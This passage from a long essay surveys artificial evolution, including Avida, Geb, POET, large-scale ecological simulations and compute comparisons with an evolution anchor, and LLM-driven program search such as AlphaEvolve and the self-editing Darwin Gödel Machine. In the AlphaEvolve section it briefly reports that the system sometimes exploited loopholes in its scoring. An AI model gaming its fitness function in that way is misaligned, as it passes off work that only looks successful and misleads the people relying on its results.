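| SUBLEQ | 60 bytes, written by hand | No |

In both SUBLEQ languages, a hand-written self-copier often took over the soup quickly, but no self-copier arose from random code even after billions of executions. The length of a self-copier is probably a large part of the reason. There are about 10^60 sequences of 25 bytes, so even if a great many of them could copy themselves, random code might almost never contain one. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect other factors to matter too.

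These experiments can't show how improbable the origin of life was, because self-copying programs are nearly certain to emerge in some programming languages and have never been observed to emerge in others, and nobody knows which language resembles early chemistry. But if an engineer wants to evolve something from random code, whether the search succeeds at all may depend on the language.

More recent systems combine spontaneous self-copying with rewards like those in Avida. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues started with random 32-byte programs for the Z80 processor and evolved both self-copying and the ability to solve mathematical problems. When they divided the programs among connected areas with different tasks, solutions to simple tasks helped solutions to harder ones evolve. In *Tapes Together Strong*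 (2026), programs draw on a single energy budget to run, interact and copy. Self-copiers still arose and developed ways of interacting that did not destroy other programs, even when they had to solve tasks together to get energy.

### Three ways of being faster than bacteria

Digital organisms go through generations much faster than bacteria. In *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale*, Moreno, Yang and colleagues (2024) estimate that Avida runs about 20,000 generations a day on one processor, compared with 6.6 a day for Lenski's bacteria. At that rate, Avida could match the 82,500 generations of Lenski's experiment in about four days.

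Most of this lead disappears when we compare the number of organisms tested. An Avida population of 10,000 produces about 200 million organisms a day, while a single flask produces about 500 million cells a day. Moreno and colleagues find that artificial life systems generally have much shorter generations than natural ones but much smaller populations. The number tested matters when the useful mutation is rare. Experiments replaying the evolution of citrate use tested 8.4 × 10^12 cells of the original ancestor, and none evolved it. One processor running Avida would need about 115 years to test as many organisms.

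More processors can reverse this result for very simple candidates. *Trackable Island-model Genetic Algorithms at Wafer Scale* (2024) describes a test on a chip the size of a dinner plate, with hundreds of thousands of small processors. The chip completed nearly 17,700 generations a second, or about 1.5 billion a day, and Moreno and colleagues estimate that such a chip could produce quadrillions of new candidates a day. But these candidates are not self-copying programs. Each has a genome of only 128 bits, 32 of which store its fitness as a number, so the chip does almost no computation to test one.

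Even quadrillions are few compared with nature as a whole. If each of the world's 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells divided only once a year, they would produce about 10^28 new cells a day.

The complexity of the adaptations is harder to compare, because there is no common unit.

| | Avida | Simple candidates on the large chip | One flask of *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generations per day | 20,000 | 1.5 billion | 6.6 |
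| Candidates per day | 200 million | Quadrillions | 500 million |
| Genome | Tens to hundreds of instructions | 128 bits | About 4.6 million DNA letters |
| Example of an adaptation | Comparing two strings of bits | A higher stored number | Feeding on citrate |

Avida compares fairly well with the bacteria in complexity if we count only the change during the experiment. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, 27 of the 35 instructions that EQU needed had arisen by mutation, while the bacteria that began to feed on citrate already had a working metabolism. But the bacterial adaptation is more complex as a whole, because it had to work inside a living cell with thousands of genes, while EQU is a small calculation that a person can write in 19 instructions.

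Avida also leaves out much of what bacteria adapt to. Adami told O'Neill that Avida couldn't simulate anything more complex than a short, virus-like genome, and that it has no equivalent of the chemistry by which cells turn genes into proteins. The ecologist Paul Rainey doubted that it could match his bacterial experiments, in which organisms interact with one another and with changing surroundings. Adami answered that many predictions of evolutionary theory don't depend on molecular details, and that newer versions of Avida had several environments. His answer supports using Avida to test general principles, but it doesn't show that a generation in Avida produces as much adaptation as a generation of bacteria.

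The computation per adaptation is more useful than any of these speeds for a forecast in FLOP. Each population in the 2003 experiment ran about 11 billion simulated instructions. With rewards for all nine functions, evolving EQU took about 23 billion instructions per successful population, counting the populations that failed. Without rewards for the simpler functions, none of the 50 populations evolved EQU in a total of 540 billion instructions.

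## Whether artificial evolution keeps producing new things, and whether scale helps

EQU was the hardest function that the Avida researchers rewarded, so a population that had evolved it had no harder function left to evolve. Life on Earth has had no such end point. Anyone who expects to get intelligence by running selection on a large computer needs evolution that is open-ended, meaning that it doesn't level off in this way, and that achieves more with more computation. Artificial life researchers have studied both requirements, but they still disagree about how to tell whether evolution is open-ended.

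### Measuring novelty that lasts

Novelty alone is easy to produce. A program that prints long random strings will almost never repeat itself, so a useful test has to distinguish successful new things from noise. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed measuring success by persistence. Channon explains their method in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*.

A researcher chooses which components of the system to track, such as genes, whole genomes or species. Each component has an activity score, which rises by one in every time step that the component is in use and no longer counts towards the total if the component disappears. Suppose a population has three genes, which have been in use for 50, 30 and 1 steps. Its diversity is 3, its total activity is 81 and its mean activity is 27. If the second gene dies out, total activity drops to 51. A population that keeps losing its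 adaptations therefore can't build up much activity, however many new ones it produces. A separate measure, new activity, covers only components that have recently reached a score high enough to suggest that they are useful.

Useless genes can also persist by luck. To measure how long luck alone preserves them, researchers run a "shadow" population next to the real one. Whenever an organism dies or two reproduce in the real population, the same happens to randomly chosen organisms in the shadow, which has the same mutation rate. Only activity above the shadow's level counts as adaptive.

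Researchers then classify the system by how these measures behave over a long run.

| Class | New activity | Diversity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive evolution | Zero | Bounded | Zero |
| 2: bounded evolution | Positive | Bounded | Bounded |
| 3a: unbounded evolution | Positive | Grows without limit | Bounded |
| 3b: unbounded evolution | Positive | Bounded | Grows without limit |
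| 3c: unbounded evolution | Positive | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Bedau and his colleagues put the fossil record in class 3, using families of species as components. They had no shadow for the history of life, so they assumed that a family which left fossils had persisted because it was well adapted. No artificial system had reached class 3. Those tested included a model of evolving strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, systems similar to Tierra, and several simulated ecologies, including Echo, Bugs and Ecolab. Bedau and his colleagues suspected that no existing artificial system would pass, and they thought that building one that did was among the field's highest priorities.

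### Geb passes the test

In 2001, Channon announced that his own system, Geb, had passed. Geb's world is a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each with room for one agent. An agent's genome is a string of bits containing rules for growing a small neural network, which takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. Agents can turn, move forward, mate with the agent in front of them, or kill it. Geb has no food and no fitness function, so selection depends entirely on what the agents do to one another.

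In every run, agents in the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to kill and mate at the same time. They activated one another's networks, which kept them all spinning and made them hard to attack. Some "rebels" then evolved to turn towards a spinning agent and hold that direction while they attacked. Later species appeared to replace these, but Channon could no longer work out what the agents were doing.

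A typical run of Geb lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million births. Diversity stayed bounded because no network could have more than 20 neurons, but mean activity kept rising, which put Geb in class 3b.

Channon then found two weaknesses in the test. The shadow population drifts further from the real one over time, so after millions of steps it gives a poor estimate of what chance alone would do in the real population. Also, when diversity is bounded, a single gene that never disappears is enough to make mean activity rise forever.

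In his revised test, he reset the shadow to a copy of the real population every 1,000 steps. A gene gained a point if it survived until the next check only in the real population, and lost a point if it survived only in the shadow. He also checked the median activity, so that a few very old genes couldn't decide the result. Geb passed again in 15 of 20 runs. In the other five, the population almost died out or stopped reproducing.

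Stout and Spector tried to fool the revised test with systems they had designed to be unlike life, but according to Channon, they didn't succeed. They found that simple fitness functions tend to force a trade-off between innovation and persistence. To produce both, a fitness function has to keep requiring new adaptations while the old ones remain useful, and they doubted that any simple function could do this.

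In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues are less confident in the classification, because they consider it relatively easy to build a system that reaches the top class without being open-ended in the sense researchers care about. The median can still mislead, since it will keep rising if selection preserves just over half of a population's genes unchanged, even if little of interest happens among the rest. Geb's result is therefore good evidence that selection remained effective for millions of steps, but it doesn't establish that the agents became more capable, especially since nobody could say what the later ones did.

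### Competing definitions

Dolson and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail test with four measures. They ignore short-lived mutants, so researchers don't need a shadow run.

| Measure | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| Change | How much the lasting lineages differ from those at the previous check |
| Novelty | How many of them have never appeared before |
| Complexity | How much of a genome matters for fitness |
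| Ecology | How diverse the coexisting organisms are |

Novelty requires change, but a population can change forever without producing anything new, as when rock, paper and scissors strategies keep replacing one another. Complexity and diversity can't keep growing without novelty. Dolson and colleagues also wanted to measure major transitions, such as the origin of multicellular organisms, but had no method for doing so. They see open-endedness as a matter of degree, and in 2019 they reported a consensus that nobody was close to building a fully open-ended system.

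They also argue that Lenski's bacteria show change, novelty and growing ecological complexity. But after more than 80,000 generations, the bacteria are still single cells living in dilute glucose, so a population can do well on these measures without making any progress towards intelligence.

In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) argue that activity statistics depend on an arbitrary choice of components and don't count an old component as new when it acquires a new function. They also argue that some of the MODES measures make sense only in Avida. Their own measure is high when a system repeatedly enters different long-lasting cycles of behaviour. It is zero for a system that settles into one cycle, and also for one that keeps producing new states and never returns to any of them.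 They present it as a sign of one aspect of open-ended evolution, not as a complete test.

A more recent proposal concerns useful information. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, consider an agent that repeatedly chooses actions and receives rewards. They define the bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ as the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach it:

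*B*(ρ) = the smallest *I*(θ; *A*) among all ways of choosing an action *A* with expected reward of at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, and *I*(θ; *A*) is the amount of information the chosen action contains about them. An environment is open-ended if some agent's average bit-equivalent can keep growing in proportion to time.

A player choosing among eight slot machines needs at most three bits of information to identify the best one. Further learning can't provide more useful information than that, so the environment is not open-ended. Zhu and Van Roy contrast this with an endless row of switches, each of which adds an unknown amount to the reward when it is on. The amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 16% of the switches are worth turning on. An agent can always find more of these, so it can keep acquiring useful information forever.

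Under this definition, endless novelty counts only if it helps the agent get more reward, so the definition suits AI forecasting better than a count of new genes does. But it covers a single learner in a fixed kind of problem. Researchers would have to extend it to apply it to a population like Geb's, whose members are part of one another's environment.

Two people can look at the same run and disagree about whether evolution has stalled, because one counts surviving genes and the other looks for new abilities. New abilities matter more for a forecast about intelligence.

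### Evolving the problems along with the solvers

One way to avoid running out of problems is to let the problems evolve too. Millhouse and colleagues report that, at the Santa Fe workshop, Ken Stanley proposed three conditions that might help evolution stay open-ended. Agents and environments should evolve together. Candidates should only have to meet a minimum standard to reproduce, because always copying the best ones makes a population converge too early. And resources should be limited, so that the whole population can't rely on the easiest opportunity.

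His system of evolving mazes met all three conditions. A maze-solver could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one solver solved it. Stanley also capped the number of solvers that could reproduce by solving the same maze, so they couldn't all specialise in the easiest one.

One participant objected that diversity should emerge by itself in a well-designed system, and that having to enforce it is a sign of failure. Stanley largely agreed, but replied that minimum standards and limited resources encourage diversity without rewarding it directly. Ofria's later experiment with Avida supports him on resources, since every population evolved EQU when the supply of inputs was limited. Dolson and colleagues describe some evidence for minimum standards, from experiments by Soros in a system called Chromaria, where coloured creatures have to find a matching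 patch of the world before they can reproduce. Change and novelty there depended on having such a standard, on new types of creature creating new ways to meet it, and on the creatures controlling how they interacted with the world. It is unknown whether these conditions are necessary in other systems, or whether they are sufficient in any system.

Rui Wang, Stanley and two colleagues built a more demanding system of this kind in 2019, called the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET). It evolves obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. Each course has its own walker, controlled by a neural network. POET repeats three steps:

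1. It makes altered copies of existing courses and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, with a preference for courses unlike earlier ones.
2. It improves each walker on its own course with evolution strategies.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a walker if another does better.

The third step matters because a skill learned on one course can solve a problem on another. When Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on some of the hardest courses, the walkers got stuck. Only walkers that had developed on other courses could solve those courses, much as EQU depended on simpler functions.

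POET could build its courses only from a few types of obstacle, such as stumps, gaps and steps, so it eventually ran short of new courses. Enhanced POET, from 2020, generates terrain with small evolving networks that can produce a much wider range of shapes. It also judges whether a course is new by how the existing walkers rank on it, instead of comparing lists of obstacles. To measure progress, the team counted the courses that met the difficulty standard when the system created them and that a walker later solved. The original system's count levelled off, while the enhanced system's count kept rising until the end of the run.

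The richer terrain removed one limit but left a higher one. Stanley conceded that a world of mazes yields only mazes, and a world of obstacle courses likewise yields only better walking. Nothing in the courses rewards a walker for communicating or using a tool, so further courses can add to the count indefinitely without bringing those abilities any closer.

### Larger worlds

In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon tested the effect of scale by changing two of Geb's limits. He varied the width of the world from 10 to 80 squares, which raised the maximum population from 100 to 6,400, and the limit on neurons per agent from 20 to 160. He ran each combination 20 times and measured complexity by the number of different genes that an agent used to grow its network.

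When Channon raised only one of the two limits, the complexity of the most complex agent appeared to approach a ceiling. When he raised both together, it kept increasing, but only logarithmically, so each additional gene required multiplying the scale by roughly the same factor. Some runs involved billions of reproductions. Channon takes the result as evidence that complexity in Geb has no fixed limit, and asks how to make it grow faster.

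Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), a Harvard-led team, tested scale in a much larger world in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. They simulated grids of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells, usually for two million steps. There is no fitness function, but agents have to collect water, energy and a nutrient called biomass to survive and reproduce. Each agent has a neural network with about 22,500 weights, which change only through random mutation when offspring inherit them.

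One set of experiments took place on a simulated beach. Agents that stray onto land usually die there of thirst, leaving their biomass behind, so food runs out in the water and piles up on land. The survivors can use this food only if they learn to walk inland, eat, and return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and counted it as having evolved when the biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. For each world size, they ran four simulations with agents that had a compass and four with agents that didn't.

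| Width of world (cells) | Mining evolved, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mining evolved, without compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Populations sometimes mined in smaller worlds, but they did so much more reliably in larger ones. World size mattered more when the agents' networks were a poor size for the task. When the networks had a single small layer, every population died out in a world 256 cells wide, but populations mined consistently in a world 512 cells wide.

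To test whether the benefit came simply from having more agents, the team compared four worlds 512 cells wide with 64 worlds 128 cells wide, which have the same total area and started with the same number of agents. Mining evolved in all four large worlds but did not evolve reliably in the small ones, where many populations died out. Aaron Walsman, who led the project, said that a larger population is less likely to be wiped out early by something harmful and has more time to recover (John 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*).

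The gains from scale stopped fairly soon. With a compass and networks of the usual size, mining evolved in all four of the original runs in worlds 256 cells wide, and in 15 of 16 runs in a larger set, so bigger worlds could barely improve the success rate. Mining began after 85,000 steps on average in those worlds and after about 57,000 in worlds 512 cells wide. The average was still about 57,000 in worlds 1,024 cells wide, which have four times the area.

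Other experiments took place in open water, where agents could also attack one another. Agents that could see nearby cells held about 41% of the world's biomass in the smaller worlds (128 cells wide) and 37% in the largest, while the share held by agents without vision fell from 35% to 15%. Vision gave a larger advantage in larger worlds, but only because blind agents did worse there. Results were also more consistent between runs in larger worlds. Populations were much larger when agents saw a patch of 7 by 7 cells than 3 by 3, but 9 by 9 made no further difference, perhaps because the agents had no memory and could do little with distant information.

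The compass mattered more than the size of the world. In a further 192 runs on the beach, populations in worlds 512 cells wide discovered mining at about six times the rate of those in worlds 128 cells wide, which have a sixteenth of the area. Having a compass raised the rate about 35-fold. The researchers supplied the compass rather than selection producing it, and they could have used far more computation on larger worlds without getting the same improvement.

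### Runaway size in Hash Chemistry

Enlarging the Harvard worlds mostly made the same behaviour more reliable. In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) found a case where a larger space produced a different kind of result. Their world is a square grid where each cell is either empty or holds one of many types of element. A group of touching cells counts as one organism. In each contest, the program picks two occupied cells at random and scores the organisms they belong to with a hash function, which turns any pattern into an essentially arbitrary number. The higher-scoring organism copies itself over the other, with some random deaths and mutations among its cells.

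In worlds up to 300 cells wide, organisms stayed at an average of two or three cells, but new patterns kept appearing, with no clear sign of levelling off. In worlds at least 320 cells wide, between 50% and 70% of runs switched to runaway growth. Average sizes across runs rose to thousands of cells, and the largest organisms had tens of thousands.

Horiguchi and Sayama traced this transition to two features of the rules, although it resembles what a believer in scale might hope for, a system that does something new once it is big enough. The program picks cells, not organisms, so an organism with twice as many cells takes part in about twice as many contests and gets more chances to copy itself. In a small world, the edges counteract this advantage by cutting off any part of a copy that would extend beyond the grid.

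To test the explanation, they joined opposite edges of the grid so that nothing was cut off. Runaway growth then occurred at every size they tried, including 200 cells wide, in 29 of 30 runs. The edges had caused the apparent threshold. A higher mutation rate also produced runaway growth in small worlds, so the size of the space was only one way to trigger it.

Runaway size is also weak evidence of complexity. Horiguchi and Sayama themselves call size a deliberately simple stand-in for it. In the large worlds, average scores tended to fall as average size rose, so the giant organisms succeeded by occupying space, not because of how their cells were arranged. Similarly, most changes deep inside Langdon's programs, which had hundreds of millions of instructions, had no effect. Lenski and colleagues had a better measure of complexity in Avida, the number of instructions essential to performing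 EQU. A comparable test here would rearrange a giant organism's cells and check whether it became less successful.

The small worlds show why a single test of open-endedness is not enough. New patterns kept appearing there while size did not increase, so the same run would pass a test based on new patterns but fail one based on growth.

### Comparing the experiments with the evolution anchor

*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) points out that single processors have gained speed only slowly since about 2000, while most hardware development has gone into running many of them in parallel. An artificial world can take advantage of this by spreading over many processors if its organisms interact mainly with their neighbours.

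Moreno and colleagues ran artificial evolution at an extreme scale, on a chip the size of a dinner plate, mainly to test whether researchers could trace ancestry at very high speeds. Selection could raise the fitness number stored in each genome but could not produce a new behaviour. The experiments therefore show that artificial evolution can use a very large parallel computer, but they don't show that it becomes more inventive on one.

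The Harvard ecology is a better comparison with Cotra's evolution anchor, because its agents have neural networks and have to survive in a world. Bejjani and colleagues don't report the computation in FLOP, but their network sizes and running times allow a rough calculation. The largest runs with vision had about 63,000 agents on average and lasted 1.7 million steps. If each of a network's 22,529 weights takes one multiplication and one addition, a decision takes about 45,000 FLOP:

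63,000 agents × 1.7 million steps × 45,000 FLOP per decision ≈ 5 × 10^15 FLOP

Extending the run to two million steps would raise this to about 6 × 10^15 FLOP. Both figures are about 25 orders of magnitude below the anchor's 10^41 FLOP. The worms in Cotra's estimate would together perform that much computation in half a nanosecond.

The run used one Nvidia H100 graphics processor for about 12 hours. At its peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, the chip could have performed 4 × 10^19 FLOP in that time.

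| | FLOP | Orders of magnitude below the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' decisions | 5 × 10^15 | 25 |
| Peak capacity of the processor during the run | 4 × 10^19 | 21 |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 0 |

The agents' networks therefore used only about 1/9,000 of the processor's capacity. The program used some of the rest to simulate the world, which included moving water downhill, growing energy, resolving collisions and working out what each agent could see. But much of the capacity probably went unused. A graphics processor reaches its peak speed when it multiplies large tables of numbers, but each agent had its own small tables, so the processor may have spent much of its time waiting for data.

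The published running times can't separate these explanations, because they cover the whole program. They do suggest that the processor was underused in small worlds. A world 1,024 cells wide has 256 times the area of one 64 cells wide, but each step took only 14 to 19 times as long. It is unclear how much capacity was idle in the largest world.

This matters for Sempere's objection that the evolution anchor leaves out the environment. If simulating the world used nearly all of the processor's capacity, it took about 9,000 times as much computation as the agents' networks, and adding an environment at the same ratio would raise the anchor to about 10^45 FLOP. If nearly all of the capacity was idle, the world may have added very little. Measuring the computation used by the world and the networks separately would narrow this range, but only for a simple grid with three resources. The ratio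 could be very different for a world rich enough to reward intelligence.

### What a failure can rule out

None of these systems has produced anything close to animal intelligence, but they used 25 orders of magnitude less computation than the anchor's 10^41 FLOP, so this is hardly evidence against the anchor. We would expect the same result whether 10^41 FLOP of selection would produce intelligence or no amount of selection on a computer would be enough.

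A plateau may only mean that the run was too short. *Evolution isn't over until you click stop* (Olson, 2013) describes a simulation that tested whether prey evolve to swarm when predators attack at random. After 1,200 generations, his usual limit, Olson saw no significant change and was ready to conclude that random attacks don't favour swarming. A colleague who worked on long-term bacterial evolution asked whether he had run the simulation for long enough. When he ran it longer, the change was statistically significant by 2,000 generations, and swarms were visible by about 20,000. Selection had favoured swarming all along, but very weakly.

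Other failures come from the design, and more computation wouldn't fix them. The Harvard agents have no memory, so they can't evolve to remember where they last found water. Similarly, Axelrod's strategies couldn't evolve to remember more than three games. These failures show the limits of the encoding that a researcher chose, so they aren't evidence that selection is weak.

Failures do count against the more specific claim that adding computation to an existing system is enough. In Geb, increasing the population stopped helping until Channon also raised the limit on neurons. In the Harvard ecology, quadrupling the area of a world that was already large enough made little difference to mining. The original POET needed a new way of generating terrain, which more running time would not have provided. In each case, people had to identify what was limiting the system and change it. This is a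 serious problem for Shulman and Bostrom's claim that faster hardware is the main requirement.

The rate of improvement is more informative than whether a system has reached intelligence, because researchers can measure it at scales they can already run. Geb's logarithmic growth is discouraging, since it implies that even enormous increases in scale would add relatively few genes. But Channon tested only a 64-fold range of population sizes (less than two orders of magnitude) and counted genes instead of abilities. Extending his curve across the remaining 25 orders of magnitude would mean assuming that nothing like a major transition changes the rate, and researchers don't know whether artificial evolution can produce one.

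## Evolutionary search in which a language model proposes the changes

Mutations were random in nearly all the systems described so far. Some researchers now use a large language model to propose the changes instead, drawing on the large amount of human-written code it was trained on. This kind of search has beaten records in mathematics and saved Google computing power. Forecasters need to know how much of that success comes from selection and how much comes from the model.

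### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

A person supplies a starting program, which can be very simple, and a fitness function that scores any program automatically. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from a store of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration, favouring high scores and variety.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt that asks a language model to improve the parent.
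3. The model writes a set of edits or a complete new program.
4. The computer runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the store.

The store usually consists of several "islands", separate populations that occasionally exchange programs. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a version that also sorts programs into bins by score, length and difference from the rest, and uses programs from neighbouring bins as some of its inspiration. Both methods stop one early success from filling the store with near-copies, the problem that slowed the genetic algorithm on the Royal Road functions.

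Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2024, pioneered this method for mathematical discovery. It used small language models to evolve a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of attempts. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), one FunSearch result took two million programs and $800 to $1,400 of cloud computing. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced FunSearch's successor in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The new system can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, uses stronger models, gives them more information, and needs only thousands of attempts. Because the models changed along with the rest of the system, the drop from millions of attempts to thousands doesn't show how much the stronger models contributed.

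### Gains in mathematics and engineering

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems where the goal is to find the best possible object of some kind, such as a dense packing. It matched the best known object on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

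It also found faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) of 14 different sizes. Its method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers uses 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method. For 56 years, nobody had found a better method that also speeds up multiplying larger matrices.

The engineering gains were smaller in percentage terms but valuable at Google's scale. An evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Another evolved program sped up one operation in the training of Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes, so it slightly sped up the training of one of its own components.

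*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao et al., 2025) describes the use of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. In most of these runs, the evolving programs were themselves search methods. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and it could try millions of candidates in that time. A count of the programs therefore leaves out nearly all of the candidates tested, and it isn't comparable with the evaluation counts of a genetic algorithm or of Avida.

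People also contributed a lot. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points, on a *q* by *q* grid. Without hints, its sets left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. When the researchers mentioned that a set could leave out about *q*^(3/2), which is far more when *q* is large, AlphaEvolve immediately came within a constant factor of this and eventually matched it. The researchers found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. They usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

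The fitness function still causes the same problems as in older systems. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring and sometimes struggled when the score did not rise smoothly towards the solution. Georgiev and colleagues think it excels at finding results that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to work out. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

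### Taking the system apart

Researchers can test what selection contributes by removing it. In one comparison, Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time, so no improvement could build on another. Results were significantly worse on both matrix multiplication and a problem about touching spheres. Results also got worse when they removed the background information from the prompt and, on matrix multiplication, when they used only a small language model.

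Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), of Sakana AI, reached a similar conclusion with *ShinkaEvolve*, which they designed to need fewer attempts. It chooses parents with high scores and few offspring, rejects near-duplicates before running them, and shifts towards whichever of several language models has recently produced the largest improvements. The main test was to maximise the sum of the radii of 26 circles fitted into a square. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's record very slightly, with only 150 programs. Always changing the starting program gave the worst results, while always changing the best program so far worked well at first but soon levelled off.

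Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) challenged this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, which compared evolutionary systems with two much simpler methods on equal budgets. One asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of the previous round's programs that ran without errors. Neither method uses scores to choose parents.

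| Test | Evolutionary system | Budget | Independent programs did as well or better | Programs in rounds did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | $20 per problem | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Programming contests | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Independent programs did worse than ShinkaEvolve on circle packing, the problem that Lange and colleagues used for their ablations, and they also did badly in the machine learning competitions, so building on earlier programs can matter a great deal. But the method that works in rounds also builds on earlier programs, and it performed comparably without favouring the high scorers. This suggests that storing earlier programs often helps because it lets changes accumulate, and that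 elaborate rules for choosing parents add little. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, so the result for any single problem may be luck.

Gideoni and colleagues found that the prompt and the way the problem was stated had larger effects than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing includes the record to beat, advice to place circles at the corners and edges, and the name of a suitable optimisation method. The winning program of Lange and colleagues used both that placement and that method. ShinkaEvolve reached its best result in all three runs with the usual prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that left out most of the advice. In another problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem by hand to allow a wider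 range of solutions, every method, including the simplest, reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

Other work still finds gains from better search methods. *TurboEvolve* (2026) has the model write several deliberately different programs at each step, because a call that produces only one program is wasted if that program is bad. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) reports a 7.2% advantage over a system called AdaEvolve. On ten of twelve datasets, its method matched AdaEvolve's final score, typically after 31 of 100 rounds. Those gains came from showing the model more measurements and telling it which parts of a program were responsible for the result, so they show the value of information as much as that of selection.

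The effect of a weaker model depends on the problem. On an easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but cost less overall, because its price per token was roughly 15 to 30 times lower. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a small open model that fell short of AlphaEvolve's score on the normal budget but passed it after 50 extra rounds. More selection can therefore make up for a weaker model when the gap is small, but these experiments don't show that this is true in general.

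### Agents that edit their own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the system that makes the changes. Their *Darwin Gödel Machine* evolves coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, edit and run code. A chosen agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature, and edits its own code to add it. If the new version can still edit code, it joins an archive, and any agent in the archive can later become a parent.

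After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the real software problems in a test called SWE-bench, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better editing tools and a procedure for trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, stayed the same during the search. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved only 19.0% of problems while the evolved one solved 59.5%, so the evolved tools helped far more here than the newer model did by itself.

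Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without each of its two main features in turn. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. When each agent could build only on the latest version, one bad change held back later versions. In the full system, the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored worse than their own parents, much like the harmful mutations on the way to EQU in Avida. This is good evidence for keeping an archive and for letting the variation operator improve. However, Claude wrote all the new tools, and people fixed the rules for choosing parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides the search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group.

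### Strong results in 2026 without an evolving population

Some of the most impressive mathematical results of 2026 came from systems that use little or no evolution. In May, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Nexus, which writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aarhus University, where one of its developers works, reports that it solved 9 of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection and proved 44 conjectures about number sequences. The basic version, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), is a set of language model agents that share nothing with each other and revise their own attempts in response to Lean's error messages. According to Gideoni and colleagues, AlphaProof Nexus's developers found that a very simple system of this sort was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs.

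*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language and that solved four open Erdős problems on its own. In August, OpenAI released results from its model Astra on ten open problems, all with computer-checked proofs. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) notes that these results include the existence of non-sofic groups and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture.

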